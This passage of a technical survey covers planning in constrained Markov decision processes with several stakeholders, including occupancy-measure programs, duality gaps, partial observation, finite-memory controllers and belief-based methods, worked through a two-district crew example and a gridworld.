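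Reduced programs are exact in some structured models. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) covers linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features. In these models, true optimal occupancies solve the relaxed programs. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2026) extends the study of linear MDPs to problems with constraints. Whether a real system has this linear structure has to be checked empirically.

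### Mixing known policies

A safer restriction is to mix existing policies. If the planner draws one of K policies at the start and follows it throughout, the resulting occupancy measure is a mixture of those policies' occupancy measures, so it satisfies the flow equations exactly. The planner only has to estimate each policy's value for each stakeholder by simulation and solve a program with K unknowns, however many states there are. The result cannot be better than the best lottery over those K policies.

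An operator may prefer to blend the policies at every step, for example by weighting one policy's action probabilities by 70% and another's by 30%. *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding the best such blend is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to arbitrary accuracy. The problem is hard because blending the action probabilities does not blend the occupancies. In the two districts, an equal blend of "never leave" and "leave at once" gives about (0.09, 1.64), while an equal lottery between them gives (0.5, 0.9).

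The problem becomes manageable when the policies' occupancy measures overlap strongly. In that case, Banijamali and colleagues find a policy almost as good as the best blend, in time linear in the number of states and polynomial in the number of policies. If all the policies visited every state equally often, blending their action probabilities would blend their occupancies in exactly the same proportions, and the problem would be linear again. "Never leave" never visits B and "leave at once" puts 90% of its weight there, so they are about as far from this condition as possible. Two similar queueing policies may come much closer.

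### Neural-network policies

A neural network can represent a policy for 10¹⁵ states because it computes action probabilities from the features instead of storing them. But the problem is not convex in the network's parameters, and for general nonconvex problems of this kind, theory guarantees only reaching a point that no small step improves. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, take gradient steps in the parameters and adjust a multiplier for the constraint. They prove that this method approaches the global optimum.

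The proof relies on the problem still being convex in the occupancy measure. Moving the occupancy measure a small fraction of the way toward the optimal one improves a concave objective by at least that fraction of the remaining gap. If a small change in the parameters can produce this move, a gradient step must also make progress. After T steps, the optimality gap and the constraint violation are at most proportional to 1/T^(1/3), so reducing this bound tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps, or a hundred times as many if the objective is strongly concave. Tightening the constraint slightly removes the violation without slowing the convergence rate.

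However, the proof assumes that the network can represent every policy and that nearby occupancy measures always correspond to nearby parameters. With 50 features and two actions, a policy consists of 10¹⁵ independent probabilities, so the network would need at least as many parameters. The assumption fails for the very models that require networks. *Last-iterate Convergence Of General Parameterized Policies In Constrained Mdps* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) includes a term for what the network cannot represent and proves convergence of the final policy instead of an average. This is more realistic, but the term is hard to measure for a large model.

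In practice, training can also produce policies that violate the constraints. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to poor starting points and approximation errors, and use a form of operator splitting to bring each update back toward satisfying the constraints. Their method did better than the alternatives on most of the tasks they tested, but this does not guarantee that it will do better on a new one.

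### Checking the policy afterwards

The planner can check any policy, whether or not it came from a convex program, by solving linear equations for its values in a small model or simulating it in a large one. If each stakeholder's return lies between 0 and 1, a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities shows that 10,000 independent runs estimate the values of five stakeholders to within 0.02 each, with 99% confidence for all five together. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states. With a discount factor of 0.9, each run can stop after 100 steps, because later steps carry less than 0.003% of the total discounted weight.

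This check would show that "always stay" gives stakeholder 2 nothing. It works equally well for a reduced program, a blend of policies or a neural network. If the planner simulates many candidates and keeps the best, that candidate needs fresh runs, because luck probably inflated its first results. Rare events also require many more runs. To be 95% confident that a crash happens in fewer than one run in a million, a planner needs about three million runs without a crash.

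Simulation can show that a policy meets its floors, but not that no better policy exists. For that, the planner needs an upper limit on the objective, such as the one from an approximate linear program that satisfies all its inequalities. Without such a limit, the planner can still trust that the policy meets its floors within the model, but can't claim that it is optimal.

### When the world model is wrong

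All these checks are relative to the model. Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, study planners who predict the transition probabilities from data. They point out that occupancies computed from a prediction generally violate the true flow equations and can score higher than any achievable policy. They penalize these violations during training, when the true probabilities are known, but only the prediction is available when the system is in use.

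Wrong probabilities affect a fixed policy in the same way as errors in the flow equations. If the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability of the next state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, each stakeholder's value is off by at most

```
γ · δ / (1 − γ)
```

A model error of 1% can change a value by up to 0.09 when the discount factor is 0.9. When the discount factor is 0.99, the limit rises to 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing.

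Every stakeholder's value comes from the same occupancies, so one error affects all the guarantees. The policy that leaves A with probability 3/23 should give values of (0.4, 1.08). If a crew that means to stay in A gets called away to B 1% of the time, the values are (0.39, 1.11), and stakeholder 1 falls below the guaranteed floor. If instead 10% of the moves to B fail, the values are (0.42, 1.03), and stakeholder 2 gets less than expected. More runs in the same faulty simulator would not reveal either problem.

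The planner can raise each floor by the largest possible error. For a model error of 1%, the floor rises by 0.09 for stakeholder 1 and by 0.18 for stakeholder 2, whose rewards go up to two. But while a single policy can meet floors of 0.4 and 1.0, no policy can meet both raised floors, 0.49 and 1.18.

Computing the worst case for the actual policy usually gives a less pessimistic result than this general formula. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents software for models that specify each transition probability only as an interval. On the largest of 35 test models, the software took 30 seconds on a GPU to compute a worst-case probability of reaching a set of states within 200 steps, while the established tool PRISM took 1,235 seconds. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) accounts for such uncertainty while optimizing the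 policy, so that the policy meets its constraints for a whole set of plausible models.

The intervals still have to contain the true probabilities, and widening them does not help if the state omits a feature that affects what happens next. If there is such a fifty-first feature, the probabilities depend on the past as well as on the 50 recorded features, and a policy that uses only those 50 acts on a partial observation of the real state.

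## The blind controller: how partial observation destroys convexity

When a controller sees only some features of the state, two states that require different actions can look the same. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding observations to an MDP. In state s, the controller receives observation o with probability β(o | s) and must choose an action without seeing s. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation and takes action a with probability π(a | o).

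Each memoryless policy still has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow equations, and every stakeholder's value is linear in it. But the achievable occupancy measures now form only part of the occupancy polytope, and that part is usually not convex. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, describe this part with polynomial equations and inequalities.

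### Why look-alike states lead to products

Suppose states s and s′ always produce the same observation. The policy must then give each action the same probability in both. This condition is linear in the action probabilities. In terms of occupancies, however, each probability is a fraction:

```
μ(s, a) / d(s) = μ(s′, a) / d(s′),   so   μ(s, a) · d(s′) = μ(s′, a) · d(s)
```

where d(s) is the total occupancy of s. Both sides of the second equation are products of unknowns.

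The simplest case is a blind controller, which gets the same observation in every state, with two actions. Writing out the totals gives

```
μ(s, 1) · [ μ(s′, 1) + μ(s′, 2) ] = μ(s′, 1) · [ μ(s, 1) + μ(s, 2) ]
```

and after cancelling the common term,

```
μ(s, 1) · μ(s′, 2) − μ(s, 2) · μ(s′, 1) = 0
```

The occupancies form a table with one row per state and one column per action. The left side is the determinant of a two-by-two block of this table, called a minor. All these minors are zero exactly when the table has rank at most one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. A blind controller's table has this form because μ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a).

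Noisy observations lead to inequalities. Suppose state 1 always gives observation 1, while state 2 gives observation 1 half the time and observation 2 otherwise. The controller then takes each action in state 2 with at least half the probability it has in state 1, and clearing the fractions gives

```
2 · μ(2, a) · d(1) ≥ μ(1, a) · d(2)
```

An inequality that links the action probabilities of n states has n different denominators, so clearing them can produce a polynomial of degree n. The degree depends on how many states an observation links. If the state determines the observation, quadratic equations are enough, however many states share an observation, because each equation needs to compare only two of them. *Algebraic optimization of sequential decision problems* (Dressler, Garrote-López and colleagues, 2022) proves this.

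Both papers assume that every policy visits every state. A program that compares all look-alike states with one reference state needs this assumption. If the policy never visits the reference state, both sides of each equation are zero and the constraint disappears.

### The blind crew

Suppose the crew in the two-district example cannot tell the districts apart, so it moves with the same probability p in both. The total occupancy of A satisfies

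```
d(A) = 0.1 + 0.9 · [ (1 − p) · d(A) + p · (1 − d(A)) ]
```

which gives d(A) = (1 + 9p)/(1 + 18p) and d(B) = 9p/(1 + 18p). The crew works with probability 1 − p wherever it is, so the values are

```
V₁ = (1 − p)(1 + 9p) / (1 + 18p)
V₂ = 18p(1 − p) / (1 + 18p)
```

With p = 0 the crew stays in A forever, and with p = 1 it shuttles back and forth. The average of these two occupancy measures is:

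| District | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.263 |
| B | 0 | 0.237 |

The minor is 0.5 × 0.237 − 0.263 × 0 ≈ 0.118, which is not zero, so no value of p produces the table. A crew with these occupancies leaves A with probability 10/29 and always leaves B, so it has to know whether it is at A or B. The blind crew's occupancy measures form a curve inside the triangle of all achievable measures, and mixtures of points on the curve generally lie off it.

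To find the best Nash product, substitute u = 1 + 18p, which runs from 1 to 19:

```
V₁ · V₂ = (19 − u)² (u² − 1) / (648u²)
```

Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

```
2u / (u² − 1) − 2/u = 2 / (19 − u),   which simplifies to   u³ = 19
```

So p = (∛19 − 1)/18, or about 0.093. The values are (0.62, 0.57), and their product is about 0.354, compared with 0.45 for a crew that sees where it is.

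| Aim | Values with sight | Values when blind | Blind crew's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | (0, 1.80) | (0.64, 0.55) | 0.084 |
| Largest Nash product | (0.50, 0.90) | (0.62, 0.57) | 0.093 |
| Max-min | (0.64, 0.64) | (0.59, 0.59) | 0.111 |
| Largest V₂ | (0, 1.80) | (0.50, 0.63) | 0.187 |

Stakeholder 2 loses the most, because a crew that often heads for B also often leaves it. The choice of welfare function matters much less than before, because the planner sets only one number and the sum, the Nash product and max-min all give it similar values. Memory would help even a blind crew. If it could count its steps, it could stay in A for six or seven steps and then move for good, which gives (0.5, 0.9) again.

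### Policies that no small change improves

With a single reward, local search works in an ordinary MDP but can stop at a suboptimal local maximum when the controller is blind. Suppose a resident of the road between the districts replaces stakeholder 2 and gets one unit for each step the crew spends moving. The blind crew moves with probability p at every step, so the resident's value is p. If we maximize V₁ + 1.1p, the objective is 1 at p = 0, falls to about 0.70 at p = 0.166 and then rises to 1.1 at p = 1. A search that starts with p below 0.166 and makes only small changes that raise the objective ends at p = 0, where the crew never moves.

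Müller and Montúfar bound the number of such points. A critical point is one where small changes in p have no first-order effect. They prove that, barring special coincidences in the rewards and probabilities, a blind controller with two actions and |S| states has at most |S| critical points strictly between p = 0 and p = 1. The two endpoints also count as critical points, so there are at most |S| + 2 in total.

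The two-district example shows where the number comes from. Every weighted sum of the crew's occupancies has the form a + bu + c/u, and its slope is zero when u² = c/b. This equation has two solutions, one for each state. Either one is negative or both are imaginary, so at most one lies in the allowed range. The bound can be too high because it counts all complex solutions.

With more actions and observations, the bounds grow quickly. These are the bounds from Dressler and colleagues for five states and three actions:

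| Number of states behind each observation | Bound on critical points |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (state fully visible) | 243 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 243 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 459 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1,683 |
| 4, 1 | 4,257 |
| 3, 2 | 4,371 |
| 5 (blind) | 9,411 |

The first row is the number of deterministic policies, 3⁵. The bounds cover only policies that use no more actions at an observation than there are states that can produce it, because some optimal memoryless policy has this form. So the controller never needs to randomize when the observation reveals the state. The true number of critical points can be far lower than the bounds. For a blind controller with three states and two actions, the general method gives a bound of 10, while Müller and Montúfar's special result gives 5.

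Their smallest experiment closely resembles the two-district example. There are two places, each action chooses where to be next, and staying in either place earns one unit. The controller starts in a random place, and half the time the second place looks like the first. The discount factor is 0.5. The best policy goes to the first place after seeing the first and to the second after seeing the second, and it achieves 0.833. Five of 15 gradient searches from random starting points ended at a suboptimal local maximum.

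The paper describes that local maximum as always choosing the first place, with a value of 0.747. But a small change improves that policy, since the controller can start staying in the second place when it observes that it is there. The actual local maximum is always choosing the second place, which has a value of exactly 0.75. If the controller acts on an observation of the first place only occasionally, it sometimes leaves the second place by mistake and then seldom stays in the first. Acting on that observation raises the value only if the controller does so most of the time.

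### Solving the polynomial program

A planner can still add the polynomial constraints to the flow equations and use a general nonlinear solver. Müller and Montúfar did this with Ipopt, an interior-point solver, which approaches a solution from inside the allowed region. On the two-place problem, Ipopt found the optimum in 0.01 seconds. A convex relaxation, which replaces the constraints with looser convex ones, confirmed that no policy does better.

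Their larger example is a grid with 13 cells, where the agent sees only the directions in which it can move. This gives seven different observations. When the agent reaches the goal, it restarts in one of two distant cells. The program has 52 unknowns, 13 linear equations and 18 quadratic ones, and Ipopt took about 0.03 seconds.

In six cells, the agent cannot tell whether it should go left or right, so the computed policy picks each with roughly even odds. If it always went left, it would never leave the area where it restarts, and if it always went right, it would move away from the goal once it got close. The agent is at the goal about 3.3% of the time, or once every 30 steps. If it could see its position and take the shortest route, it would be there about 10% of the time.

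Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, tested the occupancy program on random mazes with 7 to 199 cells, in which the agent sees the eight cells around it. They compared it with a method that adjusts the action probabilities directly and with a program that treats state values as unknowns linked by quadratic constraints. With a discount factor of 0.9999, all three methods reached similar rewards. Direct adjustment was already slow on moderate-sized mazes, and the value-based program's running time grew much faster than the occupancy program's.

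The occupancy program was also more stable. Ipopt failed to converge on about 15% of the value-based programs with discount factors of at least 0.9999, while the occupancy program's solution time appeared to fall as the discount factor approached 1. These results are good evidence that occupancies remain useful unknowns without convexity, but they don't show that the solutions were globally optimal, because Ipopt searches locally and the maze experiments included no certificate of global optimality.

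### What happens to floors and guarantees

A floor under a stakeholder's value is still a linear constraint, but points between two achievable compromises may no longer be achievable. A crew that sees can give stakeholder 1 and the roadside stakeholder 0.5 each by using the averaged occupancies in the table above. A blind crew that has to give the roadside stakeholder 0.5 must set p to at least 0.5, so stakeholder 1 gets at most 0.275.

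Maximizing Nash welfare also no longer guarantees each stakeholder at least half of their best possible value. The best possible value here is 1 for both, but the blind crew's Nash policy, with p ≈ 0.48, gives them about 0.29 and 0.48. No blind policy gives both at least half. The Frank-Wolfe method doesn't apply directly, because mixing the current occupancy measure with a new one generally gives one that no blind controller can produce.

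Dropping the polynomial constraints gives a valid upper bound on welfare. In the original example this bound is 0.45, the optimum when the crew can see the state, while the blind crew can reach only 0.354. Better sensors could add at most the difference to the Nash product, and a planner can weigh that gain against the sensors' cost.

### When the multiplier is wrong

The duality gap is the difference between the constrained optimum and the best upper bound that any multiplier gives. The usual proof that this gap is zero for constrained MDPs, as in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), mixes occupancy measures, so it does not cover memoryless policies in a POMDP.

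Take the floor of 0.5 for the roadside stakeholder. The Lagrangian is

```
V₁(p) + λ · (p − 0.5)
```

V₁ is a convex function of p, so for every λ the maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. The value is 1 − 0.5λ at one end and 0.5λ at the other. The lowest upper bound is 0.5, at λ = 1. The true optimum is 0.275, which leaves a gap of 0.225 even though shuttling satisfies the floor by a wide margin.

A planner who relies on multipliers can go wrong in several ways here. Dual ascent switches between never moving and always moving, and never tries the optimal policy, p = 0.5. Averaging the occupancies of those two policies gives values of (0.5, 0.5), which a blind crew cannot achieve with a memoryless policy. The multiplier also no longer measures how much the guarantee reduces stakeholder 1's value. At a floor of 0.5, the multiplier is 1, but tightening the floor slightly reduces that value by only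 about 0.6 per unit. The upper limit on multipliers from the lending case fails too, because it assumed a zero duality gap. It would cap λ at 0.275/0.5 = 0.55, which excludes the right multiplier. An auditor can still trust the upper limit of 0.5 on stakeholder 1's value, but comparing it with 0.275 does not show whether the proposed policy is optimal.

A nonconvex set of occupancies does not always produce a gap. In the original two-district example, the blind crew's values (V₁, V₂) lie on an arc that bulges outward, so no mixture of two points on the arc beats the arc. If stakeholder 1 must get at least 0.7, the largest sum of values is 1.18, reached at p ≈ 0.059 with values (0.70, 0.48). The multiplier, about 0.27, gives a bound equal to this sum. Because the frontier is curved, the corresponding weights also single out the right policy, which they could not do on the sighted crew's straight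 frontier.

The duality gap therefore depends on the shape of the set of achievable values. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) applies the same idea to deterministic policies, another restricted class. Their set of occupancy measures is also nonconvex, but in certain continuous models their values form a convex set, and the paper proves that the duality gap is zero in those models.

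If the crew can toss a coin at the start and remember the result, it can choose between p = 0 and p = 1 for the whole run and achieve (0.5, 0.5) in expectation, which closes the gap in the roadside example. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) proves strong duality for a convex space of policies in partially observed problems. Even with full observation, a gap can arise under other kinds of constraints. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows this for constraints that must hold for a whole set of plausible models, and *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows it for limits on the highest cost during a run.

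### Hardness by type of controller

With two actions, a planner can find a good blind policy by trying a thousand values of p. With many actions, finding the best randomized blind controller is NP-hard, as Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*. A polynomial-time method for it would therefore give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

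Their proof starts from a graph in which every vertex has three neighbors and asks for the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. Each vertex becomes a state, and action a leads to state a from everywhere. The controller pays a cost if it chooses the vertex it is already at or one of its neighbors. The occupancy of each state is then a constant plus γ times the probability of choosing it, and the expected cost is

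```
constant + πᵀ (G + I) π
```

where G has a 1 for each pair of neighbors and I is the identity matrix. If the controller spreads its choices evenly over j vertices with no edges between them, the last term is 1/j. A theorem by Motzkin and Straus says that its minimum is 1 divided by the size of the largest such set. The cost of the best blind controller therefore reveals the answer to the graph problem.

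The following table shows how hard it is to decide whether some controller of each type reaches a given expected value. The results for stationary controllers with partial observation come from Vlassis and colleagues. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) collects and extends the results for controllers that may also use the time or the history.

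| Controller | Planning period | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | finite or discounted | polynomial time |
| Blind, one action forever | discounted | polynomial time |
| Memoryless, one action per observation | discounted | NP-complete |
| Blind or memoryless, randomized | discounted | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Blind or memoryless, rule can change over time | finite | NP-complete |
| Uses the full history | finite | PSPACE-complete |
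| Uses the full history | discounted, infinite | undecidable |

NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. These are worst-case results, so they are compatible with Ipopt's fast solutions on mazes. Some models are also easy. Vlassis and colleagues show that repeating a single action forever is optimal if every action's transition probabilities are the same in both directions and costs depend only on the state, and in a particular way. The planner can then test each action.

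The problem of finding the best randomized stationary controller is hard to assign to a complexity class because the optimal probabilities can be irrational. To give stakeholder 2 as much as possible, the blind crew needs p = (√19 − 1)/18, although every number in the model is rational. A planner therefore cannot always write down the optimal policy as a list of fractions and check it. Vlassis and colleagues show that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given integer, which is not known to be in NP.

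The difficulty of a related problem, deciding whether a controller can reach a target state with at least a given probability, is known more precisely. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) show in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* that, for controllers with a fixed amount of memory, this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. According to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024), this holds even for memoryless policies, and whether such problems belong to NP is a major open question.

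Adding stakeholders can make planning harder. Bovy and colleagues study controllers that must do well in the worst of several environments. If the environments differ only in their rewards, this is max-min welfare, with one environment per stakeholder. When the planning period is finite and policies are memoryless but can change over time, the problem is NP-complete for one environment and as hard as solving polynomial systems for several. With one reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the planner can guess and check it. Max-min welfare can require randomization, and a memoryless controller has to randomize independently at each step. Choosing a deterministic policy at random before the first step would coordinate the actions across steps, but the resulting controller is generally not memoryless.

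Guarantees for individual runs are even harder. In *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, Chatterjee and Chmelík (2014) ask whether a controller can keep the long-run average reward above a threshold with probability 1, instead of only in expectation. They prove that this question is undecidable even if the controller is limited to finite memory.

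## Finite-memory planning in a gridworld: constraints under partial observation

A blind controller can do much better if it remembers its own actions. In the two-district example, the crew starts in A and every move succeeds, so it always knows where it is if it keeps track of its moves. It can then follow the same Nash policy as a crew that sees, which raises the product of the values from about 0.354 to 0.45. One bit of memory is enough, because the crew only needs to know whether it has made an even or odd number of moves.

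In most partially observed problems, the past reveals the state only with some probability. Memory still makes these problems convex, but the number of situations to plan for grows without limit. Practical methods have to truncate or approximate the memory, and many of them no longer guarantee that the policy satisfies its constraints.

### Why memory restores convexity

In the roadside example, letting the blind crew remember a coin toss was enough to close the duality gap. The crew's first action can serve as the toss, so it doesn't need a separate one before the start. The crew moves with probability 1/2 at the first step and repeats its first action at every later step.

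In the general argument, each history, the full sequence of observations and actions so far, is a state. The controller always has access to its history, so this is an MDP with a visible state, whose occupancy measures can be mixed as before. A policy that uses the full history can therefore match any lottery over policies, and the achievable lists of stakeholder values form a convex set.

There are infinitely many histories, so strong duality needs a more careful proof than in the lending case. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* proves it by working directly with policies, each of which assigns a distribution over actions to every finite history. The proof assumes countably many possible observations, finitely many actions and bounded constraint costs. If some policy satisfies the constraints with slack, optimal multipliers also exist.

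The paper states its theorem for teams whose members randomize independently, but the theorem does not hold for all such teams. Suppose two agents each choose left or right once. Stakeholder 1 gets one unit if both choose left, and stakeholder 2 gets one unit if both choose right. If stakeholder 2 has a floor of 0.5, independent choices give stakeholder 1 at most 0.09, but no multiplier gives an upper bound below 0.5. A shared coin toss would close this gap. The problem does not arise with a single controller.

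With full memory, fairness also requires only limited randomization. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, study a problem equivalent to max-min welfare for n stakeholders. They prove that a lottery over at most n deterministic policies is enough, and that the problem is PSPACE-complete whether there is one stakeholder or many. For memoryless policies that can change over time, adding stakeholders did make the problem harder.

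### Beliefs and histories

With five observations and four actions, there are 16 million possible histories after only five steps. A shorter summary is the belief, which gives the probability of each state in view of the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule updates the belief b to

```
b′(s′)  ∝  β(o | s′) · Σ over s of P(s′ | s, a) b(s)
```

where the new probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Suppose a crew thinks that A and B are equally likely and then sees a sign that is right 80% of the time. If the sign indicates B, the probability of B rises to 80%, and a second sign that agrees raises it to 94%.

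Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same prospects, so the controller needs to track only the belief. But a belief can be any point in a continuous set, so the planner again has an MDP with infinitely many states. Exact methods therefore work only for short planning periods. Within a one-hour limit, the algorithm of Brice and colleagues solved a 574-state problem over five steps, but its longest planning period was seven steps, on a 32-state problem.

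### Remembering the last few steps

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) keeps only a window of the last l actions and l + 1 observations. Each window becomes a state of a constrained MDP. The MDP's rewards, costs and transition probabilities come from the belief the controller would have if the process had started at the beginning of the window.

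This works if old information fades. The paper assumes a rate κ between 0 and 1 such that, whenever two controllers with different beliefs take the same action and see the same observation, the distance between their beliefs shrinks to at most 1 − κ times its previous value. The distance is the total probability one would have to move to turn one belief into the other. For example, if a random event put the blind crew in either district with equal probability at half of all steps, κ would be 0.5.

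After l steps, the belief from the window is within (1 − κ)^l of the belief from the full history. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this error changes the expected reward of one step by at most 2(1 − κ)^l. It also changes the probabilities of the next observation, which affects later rewards by at most 2γ(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ). These add up to 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ) per step, and summing over all discounted steps gives

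```
δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²
```

This is the largest possible difference between a policy's value in the window model and its true value, for both rewards and costs. Conversely, some window policy comes within δ(l) of the best full-history policy on both. The proof recovers this policy from occupancies of windows and actions, as in an ordinary MDP.

If the true limit on the expected cost is d, the planner can solve the window model with the stricter limit d − δ(l). Every policy that meets the stricter limit in the model also meets the original limit in reality. The theorem also requires that some policy have a cost more than 2δ(l) below d.

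The window can still be very long. The paper does not scale values by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9 they run up to 10. With κ = 0.5, an error of 0.1, or 1% of that range, requires 200/2^l ≤ 0.1, so l = 11. With four observations and four actions, the number of full windows is

```
4¹² · 4¹¹ = 4²³ ≈ 7 × 10¹³
```

An error of 10% of the range would require l = 8 and 17 billion windows. The factor of 2 in the bound is unnecessary because, with rewards between 0 and 1, an error in the belief changes the expected reward by at most the distance itself. Dropping it shortens the window by one step and reduces the number of windows by a factor of 16.

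The guarantee on reward is weaker than the guarantee on cost. Suppose δ(l) is 0.1 and some policy stays 1 below the cost limit. The theorem then allows the best reward in the window model to be up to 2.6 below the true optimum, because its bound uses the largest multiplier compatible with that slack.

The two-district example violates the assumption. If two crews, one sure it is in A and the other sure it is in B, take the same actions and see nothing, they will disagree forever, so κ would have to be zero. Once a move has dropped out of the window, the crew can no longer tell which district it is in. A single bit recording the district would be more useful than a long list of recent actions.

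### The gridworld

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent starts in the middle of the left edge. Once it reaches a goal on the opposite side, it stays there and earns one unit per step. Each step in an unsafe cell costs one unit, and the expected discounted cost must not exceed 0.692. The agent's chosen direction takes effect 70% of the time, and otherwise the direction is random. The agent sees only whether its cell is safe, at the edge, near a hazard, unsafe or the goal, and this signal is random 10% of the time.

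The researchers ran a primal-dual algorithm, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a multiplier, for 10,000 rounds. For each test run, they drew one of the 10,000 resulting policies at random and followed it throughout.

| Controller | Full windows | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| l = 0 | 5 | 1.60 | 0.68 |
| l = 1 | 100 | 1.89 | 0.54 |
| l = 2 | 2,000 | 2.75 | 0.33 |
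| l = 3 | 40,000 | 3.18 | 0.30 |
| l = 4 | 800,000 | 3.33 | 0.24 |
| Tracks the full belief | – | 3.43 | 0 |
| Sees its position | – | 4.16 | 0 |

Longer windows improve both reward and safety, but even at l = 4 the cost is 34% over the limit. That policy earns less reward and has a higher cost than the one that tracks the full belief. To get the belief-tracking policy, the researchers ran SARSOP, a solver for POMDPs without constraints, with different multipliers. They then chose at random, at the start of each run, between a policy that meets the limit and one that exceeds it.

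The excess cost comes from the short window and unfinished optimization. The researchers did not tighten the limit in the main experiment because they did not know κ. When they tightened it in a separate test with l = 3, both the cost and the reward fell. A planner who knows the model could remove the optimization error by solving the linear program instead. With l = 4, the program would have about 3.4 million unknowns, far fewer than the largest programs that current solvers handle.

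The theory gives little information about these results. If κ were 0.5, δ(4) would be 12.5, more than the largest possible value. No κ satisfies the assumption in this gridworld, because there are two beliefs that one more step brings hardly any closer together. At the start the agent knows its cell, and after a long series of goal signals it is almost certain to be at the goal. Zaccaria and colleagues mention that their results extend to a weaker condition over several steps, which may hold here.

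### Linear programs on a grid of beliefs

A planner can also keep beliefs as states but allow only a finite number of them. Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022) do this in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*. They choose a grid of beliefs and write each updated belief as a weighted average of grid points. The weights serve as transition probabilities between grid points. The planner then solves the usual linear program for occupancies, with one more constraint for the budget.

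This approximation is optimistic. Suppose the grid for the two districts contains only "certainly A" and "certainly B". The program then treats a 50–50 belief as a coin toss after which the crew knows where it is, even if the crew observes nothing. The program's optimum is therefore an upper limit on what the controller can achieve, but its policy may exceed the budget in practice.

Finer grids reduce the problem but quickly become too large. A grid that divides probabilities into tenths would need 52 billion points for the gridworld's 49 cells. Helmeczi and colleagues used 200 points for most of their problems and 1,000 for the largest, in which a robot with 129 possible states looks for valuable rocks.

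ITLP is similar to CALP, which Poupart and colleagues published in 2015, but CALP computes the weights from a single step, while ITLP recomputes them until they settle. With an infinite planning period and a discount factor of 0.9, ITLP exceeded the budget by up to 28% and CALP by up to 20%, and neither was better on all problems. On the rock problem, ITLP took 77 minutes to compute the transition probabilities and CALP took less than two, while both linear programs took a few seconds. ITLP did better with short planning periods, staying within 1% of the budget on four of the six problems.

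Some of the simulated results are higher than should be possible. In one problem, the controller must decide which of two doors hides a tiger. With the largest budget, ITLP's policy scored 10.98 on average, although the exact optimum with no budget limit is 8.51. The simulator may therefore measure a slightly different quantity from the program, which could account for part of the overruns.

The linear program can also include rules that other methods cannot easily handle. In medicine, for example, doctors generally may not choose treatments for identical patients at random. Binary variables can enforce this by limiting the policy to one action per belief. With short planning horizons, this rule reduced the reward very little on most problems, but it made the program much slower to solve.

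### Tree search guided by a multiplier

For larger problems, a controller can plan while it runs. CC-POMCP, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, simulates many possible futures from the current belief and estimates the reward and cost that follow each action. It prefers actions with a high value of

```
estimated reward − λ · estimated cost
```

plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. After each simulation, it adjusts the multiplier λ by a step of dual ascent, using the estimated cost from the current belief.

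*Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) extends the method to continuous actions and observations by adding branches to the search tree gradually. In one test, an agent in the dark has to walk toward a light to find out where it is, but a cliff lies just beyond the light. A first step of 5 is safe because the agent can still turn back, but the search estimated its future cost at 0.32, over three times the budget of 0.1, because it averaged in simulated futures where the agent walked over the cliff. When the researchers passed back only the cost of the lowest-cost next action, the estimate fell to zero and the search chose the step of 5. This correction can underestimate costs, since the controller may not choose the lowest-cost action later.

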